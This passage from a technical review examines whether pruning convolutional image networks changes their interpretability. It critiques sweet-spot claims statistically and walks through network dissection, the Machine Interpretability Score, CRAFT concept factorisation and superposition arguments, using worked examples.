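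Suppose that pruning up to a certain point changes nothing and that differences between trained networks are pure luck. Compare one unpruned network with five lightly pruned ones on accuracy and a single interpretability score, and assume the two are unrelated. If the unpruned network ranks $k$-th of the six in accuracy, there is no sweet spot only if it also has a better interpretability score than the $k-1$ networks above it. The probability of that is $1/k$. Each rank is equally likely, so the probability of finding at least one sweet spot is

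$$1 - \frac{1}{6}\left(1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{5} + \frac{1}{6}\right) \approx 0.59$$

Two separate architectures would both show a sweet spot about 35% of the time.

Cassano and colleagues seem to apply a stricter standard. They call a level for Swin only a "partial" sweet spot because one of its scores got worse, which suggests that a full one requires all six scores to improve, two for each of the three kinds of map. If accuracy and the six scores moved independently, they would all improve by luck at any one level with a probability of 1/128, or at most 4% over five levels. But the scores are not independent, because mass and rank accuracy come from the same maps, and all the maps come from the same network. If the six scores always rose and fell together, the probability over five levels would again be 59%. The true probability is somewhere in between,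 and estimating it would require repeated training runs, which the paper doesn't mention.

The extra training in every round can improve accuracy by itself, which makes accidental sweet spots more likely. If it raised accuracy at all five pruning levels, a sweet spot would appear as long as the interpretability score was higher than the unpruned network's at any one of them. The probability of that happening by chance alone is 5/6.

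The sweet spots on distorted images look even more like noise. ResNet-18 has them for silhouettes after rounds 1, 8, 10, 12 and 14, but not after the rounds in between. If a particular amount of pruning made the network rely more on shape, neighbouring levels should benefit too. Scores fluctuating around a nearly constant level would produce this scatter. With 17 datasets and at least 14 rounds, there were also at least 238 comparisons per network in which it could appear.

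Weber and colleagues trained only one network per compression rate, which limits their study more than the number of workers does. More answers would only establish whether people prefer the maps of that particular pruned network to those of that particular unpruned one. Two unpruned networks with different random starts might differ just as much. The pruned networks also received additional fine-tuning, which could have changed the maps by itself.

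A convincing test would fix the pruning level in advance, repeat the training from several random starts, and give unpruned networks the same extra training. Repeating all of Cassano and colleagues' ImageNet experiments would take a lot of compute, because every round of pruning includes a complete training run. But testing whether removing 15% of the weights helps ResNet-18 would take only three such runs per random start: the original training, one retraining after pruning, and one retraining without pruning.

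## What happens to the concepts detected by single units

Pruning could change the patterns a network responds to even if its saliency maps stay the same. Researchers can check this by comparing what each unit responds to before and after pruning. A single group of layers in ResNet-50 has 2,048 units, too many to inspect comfortably by eye, so researchers mostly use automatic scores. They have applied two such scores to pruned convolutional networks. Network dissection compares a unit's activations with labelled images, and the Machine Interpretability Score tests whether the images that strongly activate a unit look alike.

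### Network dissection, step by step

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, treat each unit as a possible detector for a labelled concept and measure how well it would do that job. Their test images come from Broden, a collection with labels for colours, textures, materials, parts, objects and scenes. Most labels apply to individual pixels, and one pixel can have several, such as "cat", "leg" and "black". The method has five steps:

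1. Run all the images through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only the top 0.5% of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the labelled ones.
5. Assign the unit its best-matching concept, provided the match exceeds a cut-off.

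The measure of the match is intersection over union (IoU), the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. With $M_k(\mathbf{x})$ for the pixels that unit $k$ marks in image $\mathbf{x}$ and $L_c(\mathbf{x})$ for the pixels labelled with concept $c$,

$$\text{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cap L_c(\mathbf{x})|}{\sum_{\mathbf{x}} |M_k(\mathbf{x}) \cup L_c(\mathbf{x})|}$$

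The sums include only images with labels in the same category as $c$, such as texture. Bau and colleagues used a cut-off of 0.04, while Frankle and Bau used 0.05 for pruned networks.

Suppose the images have 100,000 pixels in total, all with labels of every category. The unit marks the top 0.5%, which is 500 pixels.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Marked and labelled | Marked, labelled or both | IoU |
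|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 2,000 | 300 | 2,200 | 0.136 |
| Dog | 400 | 40 | 860 | 0.047 |
| Green | 20,000 | 440 | 20,060 | 0.022 |

The unit counts as a grass detector. Green does not qualify, even though 440 of the 500 marked pixels are green, because the unit marks only a small part of the green in the images. In this example, no concept that covers more than a tenth of the pixels could score above 0.05, since the 500 marked pixels would be less than 5% of the union.

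*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) objects that even in a ResNet only a small fraction of units pass an IoU of 0.04, and that the best examples Bau and colleagues show reach only 0.30. These values are low partly because each unit marks so few pixels. A unit that marked 0.5% of the pixels at random would average at most 0.005, so a cut-off of 0.05 is at least ten times the chance level.

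The paper's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that overlap with grass doesn't show that the network uses the unit to recognise grass, or that removing the unit would affect how the network handles grass. The method also depends on its labels, as Bau and colleagues acknowledge, because a unit gets no credit for responding to a recognisable pattern that is missing from Broden.

People mostly agreed with the automatic labels in later layers. Bau and colleagues tested this in an AlexNet trained to recognise places, using units whose patterns people could identify. In the last convolutional layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, for which Broden has few suitable labels, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of those written by people.

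Another experiment shows that a network can lose its interpretable units without losing accuracy. Bau and colleagues rotated the activation space of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, replacing its 256 units with random mixtures of them. The next layer could undo the mixing exactly, so the network could classify just as well, but the number of different concepts with a matching unit fell by 80%. Retraining after pruning rewards correct classification whether or not the units are recognisable, so a pruned network could similarly keep its accuracy while spreading each concept over many units.

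### Counting units in a pruned ResNet-50

Frankle and Bau appear to have been the first to test this directly. They trained three ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet from different random starts and pruned them by 20% per round with weight rewinding. They then dissected the 2,048 units in the last four layers, where they expected to find detectors for objects and scenes.

In all three networks, the number of interpretable units and the number of different concepts stayed near their original levels until 16.8% of the weights were left. Both then declined gradually, and accuracy began to fall at the same point. Accuracy was one percentage point lower with 10% of the weights left, and dropped faster after that.

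The abstract is less precise about where the decline starts. According to it, the networks kept the same number of interpretable units and concepts until "more than 90%" of the weights were removed, but 16.8% left means 83.2% removed. The first round to pass 90% leaves 8.6% of the weights, about half of that 16.8%.

The total number of interpretable units can stay stable even if many individual units change, so Frankle and Bau also followed the units that were interpretable in the original network. With 89% of the weights removed, nearly 80% of these units were still interpretable, and about 70% of those still had the same concept, so only about 56% of the originally interpretable units kept their concept. Since the total had fallen only slightly, other units must have become interpretable and replaced many of those that no longer were.

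The 80% figure is hard to judge without a chance level. If 60% of all units in the pruned network were interpretable, then about 60% of the originally interpretable units would still be interpretable even if pruning had completely reshuffled which units were interpretable. The 70% figure is more impressive, because Broden has more than a thousand concepts and two unrelated units would rarely share one. The early weights that each pruned network inherits probably explain much of this continuity. Retraining the unpruned network from the same early point would show how much units change without pruning, but the paper reports no such comparison.

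Object and scene concepts varied most between pruning levels and were the most likely to disappear under extreme pruning. Frankle and Bau suggest that losing them may be part of why accuracy falls. But they base this on only one of the three networks, and some of the variation could come from the measurement. The average scene concept in Broden has 38 sample images, compared with 854 for object parts and 59,250 for colours, so a slight change in a unit can shift its score for a scene much more than its score for a colour. A concept with only one matching unit also disappears from the count if that unit's IoU falls from 0.051 to 0.049.

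The result is fairly good evidence that removing up to 83% of the weights did not reduce the number of recognisable units in ResNet-50. It is also evidence against the idea that pruning makes units clearer, since their number never rose.

### The Machine Interpretability Score

Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, introduced an interpretability score that doesn't need labels. It automates a test for human participants. A participant sees some images that activate a unit strongly and some that activate it weakly, then has to pick which of two new images activates it strongly. This is easy if the unit responds to dog faces. If the unit's strongly activating images have nothing visible in common, the participant can only guess and will be right half the time.

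The automated version replaces the participant with DreamSim, a model trained to match people's judgements of how similar two images are. Let $E^+$ and $E^-$ be the sets of strongly and weakly activating examples, $q^+$ and $q^-$ the new images, and $s(q, E)$ the average similarity of an image to a set. The estimated probability of a correct choice is

$$p = \sigma\Big(\alpha\big[\,s(q^+,E^+) - s(q^+,E^-) - s(q^-,E^+) + s(q^-,E^-)\,\big]\Big)$$

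where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability and $\alpha$ sets how quickly the probability rises. The Machine Interpretability Score (MIS) is the average of $p$ over 20 such tests.

Suppose the strongly activating new image has an average similarity of 0.60 to the strong examples and 0.30 to the weak ones, while the other new image has average similarities of 0.35 and 0.45, respectively. The sum in brackets is 0.60 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.45 = 0.40. The paper gives $\alpha$ as 0.16, but this must be a divisor. Multiplying by 0.16 could never give a score above about 0.65, and many units score far higher. With division, $p = \sigma(0.40 / 0.16) = \sigma(2.5)$, or 0.92.

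The score predicts human performance well. Zimmermann and colleagues compared it with people's answers for 767 units from nine models and found a correlation of 0.80, close to their estimated maximum of 0.82 given the noise in the human data. They then used the score to pick the easiest and hardest units in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50, and new participants found the units picked as easiest much easier than those picked as hardest.

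Models with higher scores tended to be less accurate, though. Across 835 image models, the correlation between average MIS and ImageNet accuracy was about −0.5. When Zimmermann and colleagues trained a ResNet-50, its score was above chance before training, rose to about 0.93 during the first pass through the data, and then declined as accuracy improved. They suspect that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to interpret.

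This complicates the use of MIS on pruned networks. A higher score after pruning could mean that the units detect the same concepts more clearly, or that the network has lost its more complex detectors and now relies on simple ones.

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), which collected the human answers for the 767 units, found no meaningful relation between how sparsely a unit activates and how well people understand it. So even if pruning made units more selective, that alone wouldn't necessarily make them easier to interpret.

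### GoogLeNet and the limits of the score

von Rad and Seuffert (2024), in *Investigating the Effect of Network Pruning on Performance and Interpretability*, applied the score to pruned versions of GoogLeNet, a 2014 network that had the highest average MIS of the 835 models. (They call it the "Mechanistic Interpretability Score", but the M stands for "Machine".) They compared three kinds of pruning on ImageNet: removing individual weights across the network, removing whole filters, and removing some of the input channels that each filter receives. They call the last kind "connection sparsity". Most of the networks then had 50 passes of retraining.

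The correlation between the share of the network removed and the average MIS was 0.092. Squaring it gives 0.008, so a straight-line relation with the pruning rate would account for less than 1% of the variation in the score. This agrees with Frankle and Bau's finding that pruning doesn't steadily change how interpretable the units are. But a single correlation for all the networks would also be near zero if the score rose under light pruning and fell under heavy pruning, or if one kind of pruning raised it and another lowered it.

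The scores are also surprisingly low. All the averages in von Rad and Seuffert's plot are roughly between 0.65 and 0.75, including the one for the unpruned GoogLeNet. Zimmermann and colleagues found averages of about 0.80 to 0.91 across their models, with GoogLeNet the highest. One difference is that Zimmermann's group left out each network's first and last layers, whereas von Rad and Seuffert examined the final layer and found low scores there. Von Rad and Seuffert do not explain the gap, so for now their scores are best compared only with one another.

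Some of the networks that von Rad and Seuffert pruned without retraining still got high interpretability scores, even though their accuracy was 0.1%, which is what guessing among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would give. They point out that this need not be a contradiction, because a network might do little more than distinguish colours, which would make its units easy to predict and its classifications nearly random.

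MIS measures whether a person could predict what activates a unit, not whether the unit contributes to a correct answer or whether anyone could follow how the network reached it. A stable score after pruning is therefore quite weak evidence that the network's decisions are as understandable as before. Network dissection doesn't test how a unit contributes to the prediction either, but Frankle and Bau's counts fell when accuracy fell, while some of von Rad and Seuffert's scores stayed high when accuracy had collapsed.

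The study also includes a control that most pruning studies lack, an unpruned GoogLeNet with 50 extra passes of training. It reached 72.1% accuracy, compared with about 70.3% for the standard GoogLeNet and almost 72.3% for the best pruned network, which had lost 60% of its parameters. Most of the pruned network's apparent gain over the standard GoogLeNet therefore came from the additional training.

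### Removing the units themselves

Filter pruning deletes whole units, so the number of interpretable units can fall even if the rest don't change. Frankle and Bau thought that pruning might leave the network with too few units for all its concepts, or that the removed filters might have been unnecessary, in which case a larger share of the remaining units would be interpretable.

What happens to the concepts depends on which filters are removed. Abbasi-Asl and Yu (2021), in *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks with Applications in Interpretability*, ranked filters by how much accuracy the network loses without them. They removed the least important filter in a layer, recalculated the ranking and repeated. After they removed half the filters in one of AlexNet's convolutional layers, accuracy before retraining was 16 to 25 percentage points higher than when they ranked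 filters by the size of their weights.

To see what had disappeared, they fed a million image patches to AlexNet, looked at the nine that activated each filter most, and sorted the filters into groups by eye. They pruned each layer separately, until accuracy dropped from 57% to 54%.

| Layer | Pattern | Filters | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | All | 256 | 103 |
| 2 | Diagonal lines | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | Opposite diagonal lines | 6 | 0 |
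| 2 | Curves | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | All | 384 | 170 |
| 3 | Diagonal lines | 7 | 2 |
| 3 | Dog heads | 8 | 4 |
| 3 | Blobs | 8 | 4 |

The algorithm usually kept at least one filter from each group. Abbasi-Asl and Yu take this as a sign that it removes duplicates, but random pruning would do the same. Removing 103 of 256 filters at random would eliminate a given group of eight less than once in a thousand tries. The survival of all 14 diagonal filters in layer 2 is better evidence that the ranking reflects what the filters do, because random removal would spare all of them less than once in a thousand tries.

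Colour filters made up 15 of the first 20 filters removed from layer 1 and 14 of the first 20 from layer 2, which Abbasi-Asl and Yu interpret as a sign that shape matters more than colour for recognising objects. It's hard to tell how unusual these numbers are without knowing the share of colour filters in each whole layer. A filter that is nearly useless on average can also still be important for a few classes. *Structural Compression of Convolutional Neural Networks Based on Greedy Filter Pruning* (Abbasi-Asl and Yu, 2017), an earlier version of the work, reports that the classes that lost accuracy were mostly ones with distinctive colours, such as the European fire salamander, the lorikeet and the spiny lobster.

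The 2021 abstract describes the compressed networks as easier to interpret because they keep the variety of the original filters with "an order of magnitude fewer filters". But in the paper's own figures, the largest cut at 54% accuracy was from 384 filters to 214, a factor of 1.8. The factors of 8 to 21 elsewhere in the paper are reductions in storage, after pruning individual weights and encoding the rest more compactly. A network with about half as many filters in one layer is less work to inspect, but the study did not test whether people understood it any better.

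Abbasi-Asl and Yu's ranking can also address the objection that overlap doesn't reveal what a unit is for. They removed single filters from layer 5 and measured the loss of accuracy for each class. Removing one filter reduced accuracy most for classes such as steep arch bridges and soup bowls, which share the smooth curves in the patches that activated it. This method labels a unit by the effect of deleting it as well as by where it is active. Applying it to a network before and after weight pruning would show whether a unit that still responds to the same patterns also affects the same classes.

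### How few weights one unit may need

The units Frankle and Bau studied survived the loss of most of the network's weights, which is less surprising if each unit depends on only a few weights. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) tested this in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* by pruning a network to preserve one unit's response instead of the network's accuracy. They call the remaining connections a circuit.

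They removed whole kernels. A kernel is the two-dimensional slice of a filter that processes one input channel, so each kernel links two units. To rank the kernels, they multiplied each one's activations by the gradient of the chosen unit's response and averaged the absolute values over many images. They then deleted the lowest-ranked kernels without retraining, so the remaining circuit had already been present in the full network. To test the circuit, they measured how well the unit's activations in it correlated with its original activations across 2,000 images.

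For one filter in AlexNet's third convolutional layer, 13 of the 12,864 kernels leading to it (about 0.1%) were enough to produce activations highly correlated with the original filter's. This circuit is small enough to fit in a single diagram, which shows that the filter mainly responds to a magenta dot at the middle right of the patch it covers. An image generated to activate the original filter had suggested a far more complicated feature.

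This filter was an extreme case. Hamblin and colleagues also pruned circuits for all 896 filters in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In a version of AlexNet trained to rely on fewer kernels, the correlation stayed above 0.99 for every filter after half its kernels were removed. Under heavier pruning, some filters held up with only 0.1% of their kernels, while others deteriorated quickly.

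A small circuit for one unit doesn't mean the whole network can be equally small, because different units depend on different kernels and ordinary pruning has to preserve enough of them to keep the network accurate. Ranking kernels by the size of their weights worked worse than the gradient-based rankings, so magnitude pruning may delete small weights that a particular unit depends on. Retraining could have repaired some of this damage in Frankle and Bau's experiment.

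Some units respond to two unrelated things, and Hamblin and colleagues separated the circuits behind the two responses. A filter in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer responded to both terrier faces and metal cylinders with horizontal lines. They pruned the network once to preserve the filter's response to terriers and once to preserve its response to metal. The two resulting circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels but differed in later layers. As a control, they divided the same images at random instead of by content, and the two circuits were nearly the same.

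Pruning a whole network could therefore remove one of a unit's two responses, which would make the unit easier to interpret. It could also add a second response to a unit that previously had only one. Network dissection would miss many such changes because Bau and colleagues record only the best-matching concept for each unit, so the count changes only if that concept does.

### Repeating the measurements

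A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that repeats network dissection or MIS on a pruned convolutional network. The closest recent work is *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026), which compares dense and pruned versions of a vision transformer at several levels, including weights, single neurons and attribution maps. According to its full title, pruning made the model's weights more modular "but not its computation". In a model with modular weights, neurons form groups with strong connections inside each group and weak ones between groups. The result fits the earlier findings on single units, but it isn't a replication because transformers process images differently from convolutional networks.

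Newer tools would make a replication easier. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) describes CLIP-Dissect, which labels each unit with the closest match from a large vocabulary, using a model trained to connect images with text. The method needs no hand-labelled pixels, so it could find concepts that Broden lacks.

Studying single units may also miss changes that involve several units together. Suwal and colleagues used CRAFT to examine such combinations in their ImageNette networks and found that concepts became less coherent once 30% of the weights were removed, far below the 83% at which Frankle and Bau's counts began to fall.

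## How heavy pruning may merge concepts

The claim that heavy pruning merges distinct concepts while accuracy holds rests mainly on one analysis by Suwal and colleagues, who ran CRAFT on their ImageNette networks. Pruning may not have caused the mixing they saw, because CRAFT can group unrelated image patches under one concept even when the network keeps them apart.

### How CRAFT finds concepts

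Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, extract the concepts for one class in five steps:

1. Collect the images that the network assigns to the class, including any it gets wrong.
2. Cut crops from these images and resize them to the network's input size.
3. Run the crops through the network up to a chosen layer and average each unit's activation map, which leaves one number per unit.
4. Stack these numbers into a matrix $A$, with a row for each crop and a column for each unit, and factorise it.
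5. Rank the resulting concepts by how much they affect the class score.

The factorisation in step 4 looks for two smaller matrices without negative entries whose product comes as close as possible to $A$:

$$A \approx U W^\top, \qquad U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0$$

Each column of $W$ is a concept and lists how strongly that concept involves each unit. Each row of $U$ holds a crop's coefficients, which measure how much of each concept the crop contains. Because neither matrix has negative entries, a crop can only be a sum of concepts, which tends to make the concepts easier to recognise. The user chooses the number of concepts, called the rank. To interpret a concept, people look at the crops with the highest coefficients for it.

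For step 5, CRAFT multiplies every coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, rebuilds the activations, runs them through the rest of the network and records the class score $Y$. It repeats this many times. With $M_{\sim i}$ for the random multipliers of all concepts except $i$, the importance of concept $i$ is its total Sobol index:

$$S_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(Y \mid M_{\sim i})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}$$

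The numerator is the average variance that remains when only concept $i$ varies. Suppose the class score is $3M_1 + M_2$. All multipliers have the same variance, so the two contributions have a 9 to 1 ratio, and the indices are 0.9 and 0.1. If another factorisation of the same activations splits the first concept into two equal halves, the score becomes $1.5M_1 + 1.5M_2 + M_3$ and the indices are 0.41, 0.41 and 0.18, so the top concept's importance drops by more than half even though the network is the same.

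### How a low rank mixes two patterns

Take a layer with three units and three crops from parachute photographs. The canopy crop has the activations (4, 0, 0), a crop of water has (0, 2, 1), and a crop of fabric folds has (0, 1, 2). With three concepts, the factorisation can reproduce all three crops exactly and give each its own concept. With two, the best it can do is

$$\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&2&1\\0&1&2\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&1.5\\0&1.5\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0&0\\0&1.5&1.5\\0&1.5&1.5\end{pmatrix}$$

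The canopy still has its own concept, but water and fabric folds now share the second one with equal coefficients. Four entries are off by 0.5, for a total squared error of 1. The squared entries of $A$ add up to 26, so the error is only about 4%. Someone who sees water and fabric together in the second concept might conclude that the network confuses them, although its units respond to them differently.

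The choice of layer also matters. According to Fel and colleagues, different concepts blend together on the way to the output even in an unpruned network, because a classifier has to bring images of the same class closer together. They call this amalgamation. To clarify an unclear concept, they take the 10% of crops with the highest coefficients for it and factorise their activations again at an earlier layer. They illustrate this with the parachute class, which Suwal and colleagues also examined.

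### The parachute concepts

Suwal and colleagues ran CRAFT on the unpruned network and the five pruned ones. They used a patch size of 64 and a rank of 10, which is the default rank in the official code. The table follows their descriptions.

| Weights removed | Top concept | Importance | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yellow, magenta and red canopies against blue sky | 0.495 | Blocks of coloured fabric; sky with suspension lines |
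| 10% | Small parachutes in a clear sky | 0.449 | Red-and-white canopy stripes (0.310); mixed outdoor scenes |
| 20% | Close-up canopies in several colours | 0.374 | Blue sky (0.180); red canopies (0.143); people and gear |
| 30% | Yellow canopies mixed with red-and-white patterns | 0.358 | Water and shoreline (0.200); green fabric folds; text |
| 50% | Red canopy sections and multicoloured parachutes | 0.320 | Mostly sky (0.273); vehicles, people and beaches |
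| 70% | Suspension lines, red-and-white stripes, yellow-and-blue canopies | 0.363 | Coloured textures; canopy folds and sky; text and structures |

They conclude that concepts become less coherent from 30% pruning onwards, and that heavy pruning forces different visual patterns into fewer clusters of activations. If they are right, measuring accuracy would not reveal this change, because accuracy stayed within about 1.5 points of the unpruned network's.

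Their descriptions support only part of this. The top concept showed parachutes at every pruning level. They consider it less pure at 30% because it mixes yellow canopies with red-and-white ones, but they call the unpruned network's top concept highly distinctive even though its canopies came in three colours. At 70%, the top concept combines lines, stripes and canopies, which are all parts of a parachute.

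The second concept at 30% pruning, water and shoreline, is coherent but has little to do with parachutes. It suggests that the network relies more on backgrounds, which is a different problem from merging. The best evidence of merging is among the lower-ranked concepts at 50% and 70%, where single concepts seem to combine unrelated scenes. But some lower-ranked concepts were already mixed at 10%.

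The importance scores are also hard to interpret. The top concept's index fell steadily as pruning increased to 50%, then rose slightly. Suwal and colleagues describe the network with 70% of its weights removed as relying heavily on a single dominant concept, but that concept's index of 0.363 is lower than the top concept's in the unpruned network and in the networks with 10% and 20% removed. Total Sobol indices add up to at least 1, so the other nine concepts must have had a combined importance of at least 0.637. A falling top index could also mean that CRAFT split one canopy concept into several. At 10% pruning, for instance, the top two concepts both showed parachutes.

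The evidence is also thin. The analysis covers one class of ten, one trained network per pruning level and apparently one factorisation per network. Suwal and colleagues don't name the layer they analysed, although the layer affects how mixed the concepts look. They judged coherence by eye, without a score, and don't mention hiding the pruning level from whoever judged the crops. Such judgements can mislead in both directions. For example, crops can look alike for trivial reasons. CRAFT groups crops mainly by colour when it runs on a ResNet-50 with random weights, so a tidy set of bright canopies against blue sky needn't reflect much that the network has learned.

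### Named concepts in bird and skin-lesion networks

*Exploring the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis with Explainability Methods* approaches concepts from the other end, by starting with a list that people have already named. Ghosh and Batmanghelich fitted a post-hoc concept bottleneck model to each pruned network. This model first learns to score every named concept, such as "cone-shaped bill", from the network's activations. A linear classifier then predicts the class from those scores alone. With $c_j$ for the score of concept $j$, the class score is

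$$g(c) = \sum_j w_j c_j + b$$

The weight $w_j$ shows how much concept $j$ counts towards the class, so the concepts with the highest weights serve as the explanation.

They used a ResNet-50 and 108 named concepts for CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. For HAM10000, a collection of skin-lesion images, they used an Inception-V3 and eight concepts from dermatology. Each round of pruning removed 10% of the remaining weights. Their tables count the unpruned network as the first of 15 iterations, so the last network had been pruned 14 times and kept 23% of its weights.

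The top concepts changed considerably. For the house sparrow, the unpruned network's top three were a grey breast, black upperparts and brown as the main colour. With 77% of the weights removed, they were a grey breast, a notched tail and a cone-shaped bill. The paper's main table lists the top three concepts for each of ten species. Of the unpruned network's 30 concepts, 19 were still in the top three after 10% of the weights were removed, 12 after 27%, and 6 after 77%. The top concepts changed less for some species in the appendix. The elegant tern, for example, kept its dagger-shaped bill and capped head throughout.

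The result for skin lesions is more worrying. In the unpruned network, the top concepts for malignant lesions were a blue-whitish veil, irregular streaks and regression structures, all clinically relevant to malignancy. With 77% of the weights removed, the top three included "typical pigment network", which is clinically irrelevant to malignancy and had been the unpruned network's leading concept for benign lesions.

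But odd concepts also appeared under light pruning. After the first round, regression structures entered the top three concepts for benign lesions. With 27% of the weights removed, the top three for the white pelican were a yellow belly, yellow underparts and yellow as its main colour. With 77% removed, the list included white wings but no longer yellow. Some of this may come from fitting the concept model, because many bird concepts overlap (a buff belly and buff underparts, for example) and a linear classifier can shift weight between them with little effect on its predictions. Refitting the concept model several times on one unpruned network would show how much the lists vary without pruning.

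The bigger problem is that accuracy on CUB-200 had fallen from 84.8% to 48% with about 72% of the weights removed. Ghosh and Batmanghelich suggest that the changed concepts may explain this decline, but their results can't show whether concepts deteriorate while accuracy holds. Their Grad-CAM maps have the same limitation. These covered the bird's body in the unpruned network and also spread to the background with 77% of the weights removed.

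A concept can also change without merging with another. The concept model gives every named concept its own score, so merging wouldn't appear as two concepts becoming one. It would appear as a growing correlation between the scores of concepts that rarely occur together, which the paper doesn't report. One of its results is weak evidence against wholesale merging. While the network's own accuracy fell to 48%, the concept model's fell only from 75.7% to 66%, so the activations still carried enough information about separate concepts to identify two thirds of the birds.

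### Does a pruned network run out of room?

Suwal and colleagues pruned individual weights, which does not force a layer to use fewer activation dimensions. Global pruning could remove every weight from a few filters, but the others would still produce activation maps. CRAFT's rank was 10 at every pruning level, so the number of clusters it finds can't shrink either.

A better argument for merging is based on superposition, where a network represents more features than it has units. A feature here is any property of the input that the network responds to. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) explores how networks can do this by giving features overlapping directions in activation space, which causes some interference. Suppose a layer has two units, with fur at (1, 0), brick at (0, 1) and water at (0.7, 0.7). The next layer then can't distinguish a water crop from a crop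 with some fur and some brick. This does little harm if fur and brick rarely appear together. But a factorisation with two concepts reproduces all three patterns exactly, and water crops appear under both fur and brick.

Polysemantic units respond to several unrelated features. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) treats them as a result of features competing for capacity, the total of which can't exceed the number of dimensions. As *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises this account, a network does best when its less important features share units. That fits the ImageNette results fairly well, since the top concept always showed parachutes and most of the mixing was in lower-ranked concepts. But a factorisation with too low a rank would give the same pattern, because it would represent the largest activations as separate concepts and combine the rest.

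Capacity in this sense depends on the number of dimensions, which unstructured pruning does not change, so the argument applies only if weights are the scarce resource. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) show that they can be by proving that, for a broad class of logical tasks, computing $m$ features in superposition takes at least on the order of $m \log m$ parameters and $\sqrt{m \log m}$ neurons. They point out that the parameter bound limits how far one can sparsify a network without losing some of what it computes.

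A ten-class network is probably far from this limit. A ResNet-18 has about 11 million weights, so roughly 3.4 million remain after 70% pruning. Ignoring constant factors and counting one bit per weight, $m \log_2 m$ stays below 3.4 million for up to about 190,000 features. This figure is very rough. The theorem concerns yes-or-no functions, and it gives an upper bound that a trained network may never get near. Still, a network seems unlikely to need that many features to distinguish ten classes such as parachutes, churches and chainsaws. The network's steady accuracy also suggests that it had spare capacity.

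Even a real shortage of capacity might not cause merging. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) examined small networks trained with dropout, which switches off random units during training and so pushes the network to store each feature in several places. Dropout reduced the number of effective features by up to half. The paper interprets this as the networks discarding less essential features instead of packing them more tightly. A pruned network could likewise lose concepts instead of merging them.

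Units can also be polysemantic when a network has no shortage of capacity. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which the starting weights alone could make units polysemantic. According to *Spectral Superposition* (2026), Hesse and colleagues split polysemantic channels in a convolutional network into several channels that each respond to one concept. This worked because each concept reached the channel through a different pattern of activation in earlier layers, much as Hamblin and colleagues found for terriers and metal cylinders. A channel in a late layer can therefore look polysemantic even though earlier layers keep its concepts separate.

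### Other ways to get mixed concepts

The simplest rival explanation is that the rank, the number of concepts extracted, was fixed. Suppose that before pruning the network's activations are (4, 0, 0) for canopy, (0, 3, 0) for water and (0, 0, 0.5) for fabric folds. Two concepts capture canopy and water, and leaving out the folds adds a squared error of only 0.25, so the concepts look clean. After pruning and retraining, the network responds to folds more strongly, and the activations become those of the earlier example, with (0, 2, 1) for water and (0, 1, 2) for folds. Two concepts are no longer enough, so the second one mixes water with folds. The concepts look worse even though the network now represents more than it did before, rather than compressing its representation. A rank of 10 might have been barely enough even for the unpruned network, since the original CRAFT experiments used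 25.

A sufficient rank doesn't guarantee clean concepts either, because the factorisation usually has more than one solution, as Fel and colleagues acknowledge. With three concepts, one exact solution makes (0, 2, 1) the water concept and (0, 1, 2) the fold concept, so each crop belongs to only one concept. Another exact solution uses the individual units as concepts. The water crop has coefficients of 2 and 1 for the last two concepts and the fold crop has 1 and 2, so both concepts contain both patterns. The algorithm's starting point can affect which solution it finds.

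Researchers have documented this kind of instability in sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rebuild activations from a few features at a time. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) cites Paulo and Belrose, who found that different training runs produced substantially different sets of features. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes a more stable version for large vision models. CRAFT's factorisation may be more stable too, but Suwal and colleagues don't report repeated runs.

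They also fitted a new factorisation to every network, so both the network and the factorisation changed. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) separates the two effects in language models by testing whether a sparse autoencoder trained on the original model still works after pruning. Middle layers were the most sensitive. This approach would work poorly on the ImageNette networks because their surviving weights were reset to their starting values before every retraining, so a unit might play a different role in each network. It would suit networks pruned without retraining.

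The images can also differ between networks, because CRAFT uses whatever each network classifies as a parachute, and networks with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. If one of the pruned networks misclassified some garbage trucks, petrol pumps or churches as parachutes, crops from those images would enter the factorisation. That could explain some of the vehicles, text and structures in the heavily pruned networks' concepts, although photographs of parachutes can also contain these. Using the same images for all six networks would rule this out.

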